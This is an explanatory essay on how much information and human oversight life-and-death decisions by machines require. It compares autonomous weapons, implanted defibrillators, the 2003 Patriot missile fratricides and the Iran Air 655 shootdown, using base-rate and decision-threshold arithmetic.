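# Life-and-Death Decisions by Machines: The Information and Oversight They Would Require

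## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, selects and carries out an action without a further human decision. An autonomous weapon is an autonomous system that selects and attacks targets. Some autonomous systems can kill or save a person within seconds, in medicine and on the roads as well as in war. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and governments disagree about how much a machine would have to detect or store before such an act could be justified, and about what control and accountability people should keep.

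Suppose a drone has a camera and a stored model of what an armed fighter looks like, but no radio link, so nobody else can see its images or correct it. The camera shows a man walking toward a village with something long over his shoulder. Villagers may die if he is a fighter and the drone doesn't fire, but if he is a farmer with a hoe and it does, he dies. Armies have begun to use somewhat similar machines. A Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

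### Deciding and executing a rule

Many writers call what the drone does next a decision. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, describes them as systems that may independently decide whether to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, rejects that description. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that the machine performs technical tasks. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) likewise separates "making choices" from "executing processes" and holds that machines have so far only executed processes.

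Engineers tend to draw the line elsewhere. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a robotics professor and former United States Navy pilot distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which interpret unstructured surroundings and choose among alternatives under uncertainty. By that standard the drone over the village does decide, because a long object on a shoulder is ambiguous. Bellaby's *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) uses a stricter standard. It calls a gun that fires at whatever crosses a line automatic, and a weapon that works through complicated learned steps autonomous. But the second weapon must still follow its programming, and Bellaby reserves the term "autonomy" for a machine that could reflect on its instructions and reject them. Lundgren and Wood see no clear technical boundary between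 automated and autonomous machines and prefer a sliding scale. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum.

The choice of definition has political effects. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The United States definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator, which includes some missile interceptors and even landmines. This broader definition is more useful for judging a particular death, because investigators can find out whether anyone intervened after activation but have no agreed way to test whether a machine understood intent.

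The ICRC has good reason to trace the decision to a person, but autonomous weapons change what that person decides. A commander who orders a shot at a man has decided to kill that man, while one who activates an autonomous weapon has decided to attack whatever matches a description and probably will not know who or what will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when.

### Onboard data and the human loop

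Onboard data is what the machine senses itself and what people loaded into it beforehand. It excludes anything a person or network supplies while the machine is acting. In an autonomous weapon, the loaded data includes a target profile. This is a generalized description, such as a shape, a speed or a heat signature, that sensor readings must match before the weapon applies force.

Loaded data can go out of date, or be wrong from the start. In May 1999 a satellite-guided American bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse, partly because of faulty maps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into AI systems, would let a machine without communications work from its "last snapshot", but only within validity limits that people had set. The machine's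 own sensors can provide more current data. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a targeted building after launch. A missile that detected the child and turned away would prevent a death that the person who fired it could not prevent.

Fresh data may still be insufficient. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies a target using its own image classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. If an enemy cuts its communications, it has only its camera and internal software, and it may have to withdraw even if its identification happens to be correct. To show that a correct identification can be luck, Devitt gives the example of a soldier who sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion is true, but the evidence did not support it, because the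 organization helps fighters too. One remedy, which Devitt takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is to ask whether the belief would have changed if the facts had been different. For the drone over the village, the question is whether it would have held its fire if the long object had been a hoe.

How far people can make up for such gaps depends on where they stand in relation to the machine's control loop:

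- With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the particular action. A remote operator makes the final decision to fire from a Reaper drone.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it in time. Crews can cancel an attack by the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the particular action once the machine has started. A buried landmine explodes under whoever steps on it.

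Nor is the absence of approval peculiar to weapons: an implanted defibrillator shocks a patient's heart without asking anyone.

These labels describe an arrangement that may give a person very little influence. Technology and Society notes that even someone paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react. Even when there is plenty of time, an approval can be made meaningless by automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should make them doubt it.

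### What the laws of war require someone to find out

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, imposes three duties that require information. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify targets, limit civilian harm and call off an attack that proves unlawful.

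A camera captures only some of the relevant facts. The ICRC explains that a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for money keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy temporarily loses it. The two thefts may look identical. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it. Military advantage depends on the wider campaign, which the drone's sensors don't observe. Machines do better with objects that are military by nature, such as submarines, whose sonar signatures are hard to confuse with those of merchant ships. The ICRC holds that, because nobody intervenes after activation, the user must judge every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and time in which the weapon is active.

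### How often a match is right

Suppose a sensor flags 95% of the fighters it examines and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. Each wrongly flagged civilian is a false positive, a case in which the machine detects a target that isn't there. The chance that a flag is right depends on these two rates and on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the machine examines.

Among 1,000 people of whom 20 are fighters, the sensor flags 19 of the fighters. It also flags 2% of the 980 civilians, which is about 20 people. A flag is therefore right about half the time. Put the same sensor where 900 of the 1,000 are fighters and it flags 855 fighters and 2 civilians, so that a flag is right more than 99% of the time. In general, if r is the base rate, the probability p that a flag is right is

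p = 0.95r / (0.95r + 0.02(1 − r)).

The manufacturer can measure the 95% detection rate and the 2% false-alarm rate on a test range, provided the range resembles the battlefield. The base rate, which is the share of people present who are fighters, varies by place and time, and it falls when villagers come home. A second look may not help. If the errors were independent, a person flagged twice would be a fighter about 98% of the time, even among the 20 fighters and 980 civilians. But a hoe that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

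The arithmetic also helps explain current practice. According to the ICRC, militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and generally against objects such as missiles and radars. Those restrictions keep the base rate high, so a good record under them is weak evidence of how the same technology would perform in a town.

### How sure is sure enough

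A probability does not by itself tell anyone whether to act. Let B be the good done by acting rightly and C the harm done by acting wrongly, both measured against holding back. Acting brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)C. Holding back counts as zero. Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

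The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Acting is better than holding back only if p, the probability that the machine is right, exceeds it. If C is nine times B, p must exceed 0.9. The flag among 20 fighters and 980 civilians falls far short of that. With the same sensor, about 160 of the 1,000 people would have to be fighters for a flag to meet the threshold. With only 20 fighters, the rate of wrong flags would have to drop from 2% to about 0.2%.

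Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be for treating a patient to have the same expected value as not treating. In the two extreme cases given in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

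People, not sensors, supply B and C, whether by argument or by leaving a default in the software. A threshold of 0.9 means that someone has counted one wrongful killing as heavily as nine missed chances to act rightly. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of software for selecting heart patients for an invasive test, likewise explains that the threshold reflects the relative harm people assign to the two kinds of error. It calculates the model's net benefit across thresholds from 0 to 0.95.

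Weighing B against C can also give repugnant answers. If a fighter could kill ten villagers and each life counts equally, B is ten times C and the threshold drops to about 9%. The rule would then permit the drone to kill a man who is nine times likelier to be a farmer than a fighter. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, considers such permissions a fatal defect of pure balancing, and would forbid soldiers to kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the stakes. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, replies that a test of belief raises conceptual and practical problems, and sets the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. *In Dubious Battle* rejects the threshold approach to killing under uncertainty in favor of a broader decision-theoretic account, and *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* disputes the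 habit of treating the certainty the law requires as one fixed level. Programmers could build a minimum like Haque's or Ferzan's into a weapon alongside the formula, but a person would still have to choose that minimum, and the weapon would need a trustworthy p to compare with it.

### Three objections that people run together

Critics of autonomous weapons often make three claims together, and each needs different evidence. They say that the machines make mistakes, that nobody would be held accountable for the mistakes, and that machines should not kill people even if both problems were solved.

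The accuracy objection is that machines are not good enough at identifying whom or what they may attack. Bellaby cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argues that sensors might establish that something is human but not much else. Better machines could make this claim false. Technology and Society judged the computer vision of 2019 deeply flawed, yet argued that if machines ever proved better than people at such targeting, there would be an obligation to use them. People also misidentify targets, so machines could conceivably do better. In 1994 American fighter pilots mistook two of their own army's helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. Investigators in one inquiry counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

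The answerability objection concerns what happens after a wrongful death. A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes such a death and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Bellaby denies that responsibility passes to the machine, but is troubled that people must then take the blame for acts they could neither control nor reasonably predict. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), told a United Nations meeting that accountability requires meaningful human control, which means that people must understand and influence a use of force enough to be answerable for it. The former pilot in Technology and Society calls that phrase ill-defined, since it could mean launching a weapon from thousands of miles away or watching it until impact. The pilot would instead have people certify targets and machines beforehand, and would end the legal protection that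 American weapons makers have against claims over battlefield accidents. These changes might settle who pays, but they would not answer Bellaby's worry about fairness unless the people who certified the weapon could foresee what it would do.

According to the delegation objection, leaving a killing to a machine is wrong however accurate the machine is. The United Nations Secretary-General and the ICRC's president took this position in August 2026, when they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). If a weapon never hit a civilian and an officer accepted full liability for it, the objections about accuracy and answerability would no longer apply, but the delegation objection still would. Anyone who holds it must therefore be prepared to forbid a machine that would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do.

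### Four questions to put to each case

An account of what information the machine had and lacked covers the sensor readings, the loaded data, and the base rate and values of B and C that somebody built in.

Assessing human oversight of a machine's decision requires knowing who could have stopped it and how much time they had. A supervisor with ten seconds and another source of information is better placed to intervene than one with half a second and only the machine's own display.

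Investigators need a record of the machine's decision to tell whether a fault lay in the sensor reading, the threshold or the order. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes logging who authorized an engagement and under which instrument, but leaves judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

When a machine's decision leads to a death, courts, armies and companies may each name a different person as accountable, or no one, and the person they name may not be the one who could have prevented the death.

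## The implanted defibrillator: a machine that already decides alone

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), usually placed under the skin of the chest, monitors a patient's heartbeat and can end a deadly rhythm with an electric shock. Doctors offer it to people who have survived such a rhythm and to people whose heart disease puts them at high risk of a first one. The most dangerous rhythm is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and stop pumping blood. The patient faints within seconds and usually dies within minutes unless a shock restores the beat. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that also begins in the lower chambers, may turn into fibrillation or may stop without treatment. The heart can also race for reasons that don't require a shock, such as exercise or atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. An ICD has to distinguish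 these cases and decide whether to deliver a shock without a person's approval.

### From heartbeat to shock

In *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe the steps their employer's devices follow. Other manufacturers' devices differ in the details.

1. Electrodes in the heart pick up the electrical signal of each beat. The device filters out other signals and measures the interval since the last beat.
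2. The device compares each interval with rate zones that a physician has set. With two zones, the factory settings start at 160 beats a minute for tachycardia and 200 for fibrillation.
3. When eight of the last ten intervals are fast enough for a zone, the device declares an episode and starts a timer. If fewer than six of the ten stay fast, the timer returns to zero.
4. When the timer runs out, the device applies whichever further tests the physician has switched on. A gradual rise in rate points to exercise, and an uneven rhythm points to atrial fibrillation. The device can also compare the shape of each beat with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. A close match, by default 94%, counts as harmless.
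5. If no test blocks treatment, the device either sends a burst of small, rapid pulses that may break the rhythm, called antitachycardia pacing, or charges for a shock.
6. Before it fires, the device can check that the rhythm is still there. Physicians can also program a "committed" shock, which goes ahead regardless.

The device treats by default and holds back only if a test result gives a reason to. If it has no template to compare the rhythm with, it counts the rhythm as a mismatch. Physicians can add another timer that overrides the tests and forces treatment if the heart keeps racing. These defaults set a low threshold for treatment, which makes sense if a correct shock saves a life and a wrong one mainly causes pain.

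An ICD therefore works from the timing and shape of heartbeats, a template and some numbers. It normally can't measure blood pressure or detect whether the patient is awake, driving or standing on a ladder. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) calls a check on whether blood is still circulating properly the "ultimate discriminator" between necessary and unnecessary shocks.

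### How often the shock is wrong

An inappropriate shock is a false positive, in which the ICD fires although the heart is not in a dangerous ventricular rhythm. In *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) followed 2,998 adults in Copenhagen for a median of 4.3 years. They found that 12.1% had an appropriate shock and 2.7% had an inappropriate one. The most common cause of inappropriate shocks was atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter.

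A newer type of ICD, whose wire lies under the breastbone outside the heart, gives inappropriate shocks much more often. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (Boersma, Amin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 7.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year, while 5.9% had an appropriate one. In about 40% of the episodes that led to inappropriate shocks, the device had picked up signals from outside the heart, and in another 31% it had counted signals from the upper chambers as beats. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a population study covering 14 years, reports a higher share, with 22% of patients receiving inappropriate shocks.

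A setting can cause an error even when the sensing works. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 40-year-old woman who came to a clinic after six shocks. Her heart had been racing at 155 beats a minute in a rhythm that needed no shock, and for 127 seconds the device correctly withheld a shock. Then the rate jumped into the fibrillation zone and the device began to charge. Her heart slowed again while it charged. As a last safety check, the device would have canceled the shock after five beats at a normal rate. But it also had a zone that only recorded rates between 120 and 183, and beats in that zone did not count as normal, so the shock was not canceled.

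A device can also give an appropriate shock by mistake. *Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shock* describes a woman who had a real ventricular tachycardia of about 170 beats a minute, which was too slow for her device's detection zone. The device counted beats twice, calculated a higher rate and shocked her. Devitt worries about this kind of lucky success in weapons, and a tally of appropriate shocks would include this one.

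Such tallies also overstate the number of lives saved. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* points out that ending a ventricular rhythm does not prove the patient would have died of it. Noordman and colleagues cite research in which about 35% of ventricular tachycardias stopped without treatment, and an estimate that fewer than a third of ICD treatments save a life.

### MADIT-RIT and the cost of acting early

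Physicians used to set ICDs to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates because they thought waiting risked sudden death. The MADIT-RIT trial, which Boston Scientific funded, tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three sets of ICD settings. None of the patients had ever had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The figures below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012).

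| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| At 170–199 beats a minute | treat after 2.5 seconds | monitor only | treat after 60 seconds |
| At 200 or more | treat after 1 second | treat after 2.5 seconds | treat after 12 seconds (2.5 from 250) |
| Any inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Any appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
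| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Most of the inappropriate treatment was pacing, and the differences in inappropriate shocks were small enough to be due to chance. The differences in deaths were more striking, with the percentages working out to 34 under conventional settings, 16 under high-rate settings and 21 under delayed ones. The difference between conventional and high-rate settings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the difference between conventional and delayed settings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Appropriate treatment fell as well, probably because many of the slower tachycardias stopped before a device set to wait longer would have acted.

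Nobody is sure why fewer patients died, and the American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating". It suggested that pacing might do harm. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) examined the 71 deaths and found that inappropriate treatment was associated with 2.6 times the risk of dying, but that appropriate pacing alone was not associated with any added risk. Sicker hearts may simply set off more treatment. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a comparison in which repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse outlook, while shocks from a faulty wire were not. However, illness is a poor explanation for the difference in deaths between the groups, because random assignment should have spread the sickest patients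 evenly.

Raising the rate cut-off or lengthening the wait raises the decision threshold, so the device acts only on stronger evidence. The old settings reflected an assumption that an unneeded burst of pacing did almost no harm. If the trial is right, the harm of acting wrongly, C in the threshold formula, was larger than physicians had assumed, and setting the device to account for this would save about 17 lives in every 500 patients over an average of 1.4 years.

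The delayed and high-rate settings save some patients but put others at risk. Someone whose tachycardia settles at 185 beats a minute gets treatment within seconds under the conventional settings, after a minute under the delayed ones and not at all under the high-rate ones. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, acknowledge reports of patients harmed under the recommended settings. They add that patients who avoid an unnecessary treatment never find out, while a device that fails to treat a deadly rhythm records the failure in detail. They therefore want randomized trials and large registries to count for more than individual cases. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow when a device has recorded a patient's death.

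### What has changed since

The 2015 statement and its 2019 update are still the usual reference. *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025), which tested the recommended settings in Asian patients, reports that Western clinicians have widely adopted them. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, published in September 2026, describes settings close to those of MADIT-RIT's high-rate group. The devices monitor rhythms between 170 and 200 beats a minute without treating them. Above 200, they wait until 30 of the last 40 beats are fast before treating, which takes about nine seconds.

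Frodi and colleagues in Copenhagen calculated that, over about four years, one in 36 patients with implants from 2010 to 2015 had an inappropriate shock, compared with one in 86 patients with later implants. Appropriate shocks also became rarer, from one patient in eight to one in 15, so better drugs may explain part of the change. New settings do not reach everyone at once. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that devices programmed before the trials far outnumber the new ones implanted each year.

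Detection software has improved too. In the main trial of the ICD with its wire under the breastbone, 9.8% of patients had an inappropriate shock in the first year. According to *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*, a simulation on that trial's recordings predicted that an algorithm called Smart Sense would cut the rate by 29% without increasing the number of dangerous rhythms missed. Boersma and colleagues later found a rate of 7.1% with Smart Sense in use, 28% lower than in the main trial, although the patients were different.

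Machine learning has so far mostly helped clinicians sort through alerts and diagnose rhythms. Devices that adjust their own programming from continuous feedback are a subject of research, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a review from December 2025. Physicians now control a defibrillator mainly by choosing its settings, and a device that adjusted its own settings would weaken that control.

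### Oversight before and after the shock

Most ICD treatments come within ten seconds of the start of an abnormal rhythm, so in practice the human is out of the loop. Hospital staff can suspend shocks from most models by holding a magnet over the device, but a patient who collapses at home has no such help. Some wearable defibrillators put a human on the loop, because the wearer can cancel a shock by pressing two buttons at once.

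Noordman and colleagues propose something similar for implants, with an alarm on the patient's phone and a button to postpone treatment. A patient who has fainted can't press the button, so a failure to press it would be evidence of danger. But an alarm could distract a driver, and a bystander or a hacker could block a shock that the patient needs.

Nearly all other oversight comes before or after the event. Regulators require trials before they approve a new system. Hodson (2026), in *AtaCor Medical Enrolls First Patient in ALARION-EV Pivotal Trial*, reports that one trial that began in 2026 will follow as many as 280 patients for at least six months to support a United States application. A physician then chooses the settings, ideally after discussing the patient's wishes with them.

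After an episode, the device's memory holds the heart signals from before and during it, and clinicians can measure them beat by beat. In Boersma's registry, an independent committee used such data to judge whether each treatment was appropriate. Clinics can also collect recordings remotely, which helps staff spot problems sooner and so reduces inappropriate shocks. Of 26 Copenhagen patients whose first inappropriate shock came after the start of 2017, 15 had their devices reprogrammed.

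Manufacturers issue recalls and corrections when a fault affects a whole product line. An April 2026 safety alert on the Heart Rhythm Society's *Fellows-in-Training and Early Career Physician Council* page concerns a software update for Boston Scientific pacemakers, which are related implants. Patients may also have a defibrillator's shock function turned off, and some near death do so to avoid painful shocks in their last hours. Boersma and colleagues record one patient whose device was off because of an end-of-life decision.

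Legal responsibility for a death is less clear. A physician who chose careless settings can face a malpractice claim. But since the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, patients in the United States generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a device that passed the strictest federal review. A death that results from an approved design and reasonable settings may therefore leave nobody liable, even when the device has fully recorded the event.

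### Why so few people object

An ICD decides whether to shock a patient's heart without human approval, and a wrong shock or a failure to shock can kill the patient. Yet there is no campaign to ban it. Several explanations are plausible, but some of them would not apply to a machine that harms people who neither chose it nor stand to gain from it.

Consent is the most familiar justification. The patient agreed to the implant and can withdraw that agreement. But few patients could say what their rate cut-off is, so their consent is less informed than it seems. Young children have ICDs because their parents agreed, and the implant is justified because it serves the child's interests. Consent cannot justify a machine's decisions about third parties, such as the farmer with the hoe or a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, because they never agreed to anything.

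The patient who benefits from an ICD also bears the risk that it will fire wrongly, so nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. This is probably the strongest explanation, but it holds only while the benefit is real, and recent evidence has put that in doubt for some patients. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Plötzlicher Herztod* (2026) reports a German-led analysis of 32,214 people with badly weakened hearts after a heart attack. The survival advantage of those with an ICD shrank over two decades and was undetectable in the most recent data. A randomized trial is meant to settle whether routine implants are still justified. *Interpreting CMR GUIDE’s Mixed Results for ICD Implantation, With Joseph Selvanayagam, MBBS* (Selvanayagam, 2026) discusses another trial, in which ICDs did not achieve the main goal but reduced sudden death among younger patients. Doctors can respond to such findings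 by implanting fewer devices. With a weapon, the villagers would get the benefit and the farmer would bear the risk, so no survival figure could make the arrangement good for him.

It also helps that the question is narrow. An ICD has to establish whether one heart is in a rhythm that a shock could end, and it can compare that rhythm with the heart's normal one. A machine that endangers third parties could share this advantage if its targets were distinctive enough, as submarines are. The advantage disappears when the question is whether a stranger is a fighter, because no sensor has a template of that stranger's normal conduct and the answer depends partly on law.

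Cardiologists can usually use a defibrillator's recordings to check whether it judged the heart rhythm correctly, but not whether the patient would have died without the shock. The patient has usually survived to benefit from any correction. A weapon could store equally good recordings, and they might show that the long object a man was carrying was a hoe. The recordings would help investigators and future villagers, but the man would already be dead.

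Lack of time is a good reason to leave a human out when the heart is fibrillating, but it shouldn't be accepted too readily. Physicians had believed that seconds mattered at heart rates where MADIT-RIT found that waiting a full minute led to no more fainting. Urgency can also justify automation where third parties are at risk, for instance if a missile is about to hit a city. But it explains only why nobody approves the act, not why a particular bystander should be harmed by a mistake.

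An ICD also has a different purpose from a weapon, which may kill the person it selects when it works properly. A properly working ICD kills no one, so people who object to delegating killing can accept ICDs without contradiction. The broader objection that no machine should ever make a decision on which a life depends would require doctors to switch off every ICD.

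## The Patriot missile battery in 2003: a crew with seconds to object

An implanted defibrillator acts alone because a patient in fibrillation can't wait for a doctor. Soldiers operating the Patriot, the United States Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, are also short of time, but they sit at the controls and can overrule it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen.

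### How a Patriot classifies and fires

Eighteen countries operate the Patriot, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows each object in the sky, and a computer keeps a running record, called a track, of the object's movement.

The computer classifies tracks partly by flight profile, which is an object's speed, altitude and path. A ballistic missile follows an arc toward its target. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so it may fly straight at the battery. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which the battery sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The lack of a reply counts toward a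 hostile classification, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode a human is in the loop, while in automatic mode the human is only on the loop, meaning that the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. Their main job is to add context that the radar lacks.

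Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriots work lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Attitudes changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the experience made the Army complacent. He also criticizes the mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence what the computer does next.

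### The Tornado: a minute and no second source

Early on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol that marked the plane as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried its IFF (identification friend or foe) system, got no answer and fired in self-defense, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

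The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes a board of inquiry's finding that the Tornado's descent met the Patriot's computer criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

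Other information never reached the crew. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly plane with a broken transponder.

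The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their exercises had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms.

### The F/A-18: an order that meant more than the officer knew

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the batteries could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

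On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. Returning the launchers to ready let them fire, and White died.

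The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a military finding that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook a Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. More people had agreed on the target than in the Tornado case, but their agreement was weak evidence if the same interference had misled them all, just as a second camera frame adds little if the hoe still looks like a rifle.

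The false classification also left the crew less time. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for direct human participation, so a plane that the computer labels a ballistic missile gets the least human scrutiny. Once the interceptor was in the air, the director could only abort it. An Army board later decided that he had enough evidence to do so, a judgment that Hawley attributes to hindsight.

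### A few missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, which is fewer than once per 20,000 sorties. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by American units, so two of the 11, or 18%, destroyed a friendly aircraft.

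Both figures can be true because real missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. For only 1% of engagements to be wrong, with the same nine missiles and air traffic, the batteries could have fired on no more than one friendly flight in about 450,000. The Defense Science Board adds that with some 60 batteries in the field, Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur.

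The overall figure also combines results for different types of target. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. The only target that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, so the war produced no evidence that this classification was ever right.

The Army had some warning from operational tests, which had shown that Patriots could misclassify tracks. Hawley found that developers had not fully corrected the fault and that crew training did not cover it. A press account in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter who was in a Patriot command post as operators watched what looked like an incoming missile. A technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

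Pilots also made mistakes. On March 24 a Patriot locked its radar on an American F-16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The Defense Science Board describes an American pilot mistaking a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and firing on it.

### Iran Air 655: good data and a wrong report

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar data with other information and displayed it to the crew. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, and the captain made the decision to fire.

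Investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the sensor data accurately showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. But the captain heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward his ship.

The F-14 report probably began with a badly aimed IFF query. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military planes. His equipment kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. He then read a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, which may have come from a plane on the ground, and announced an F-14. The crew had checked a timetable of civilian flights, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late.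 It also didn't answer radio warnings, probably because its pilots were busy with air traffic control.

The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Three colleagues shared his belief. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him, and the large display the captain was using couldn't show altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress reject data that conflicts with what they already believe. After the shootdown, the crew reported that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. The tapes show that it was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell toward the sea.

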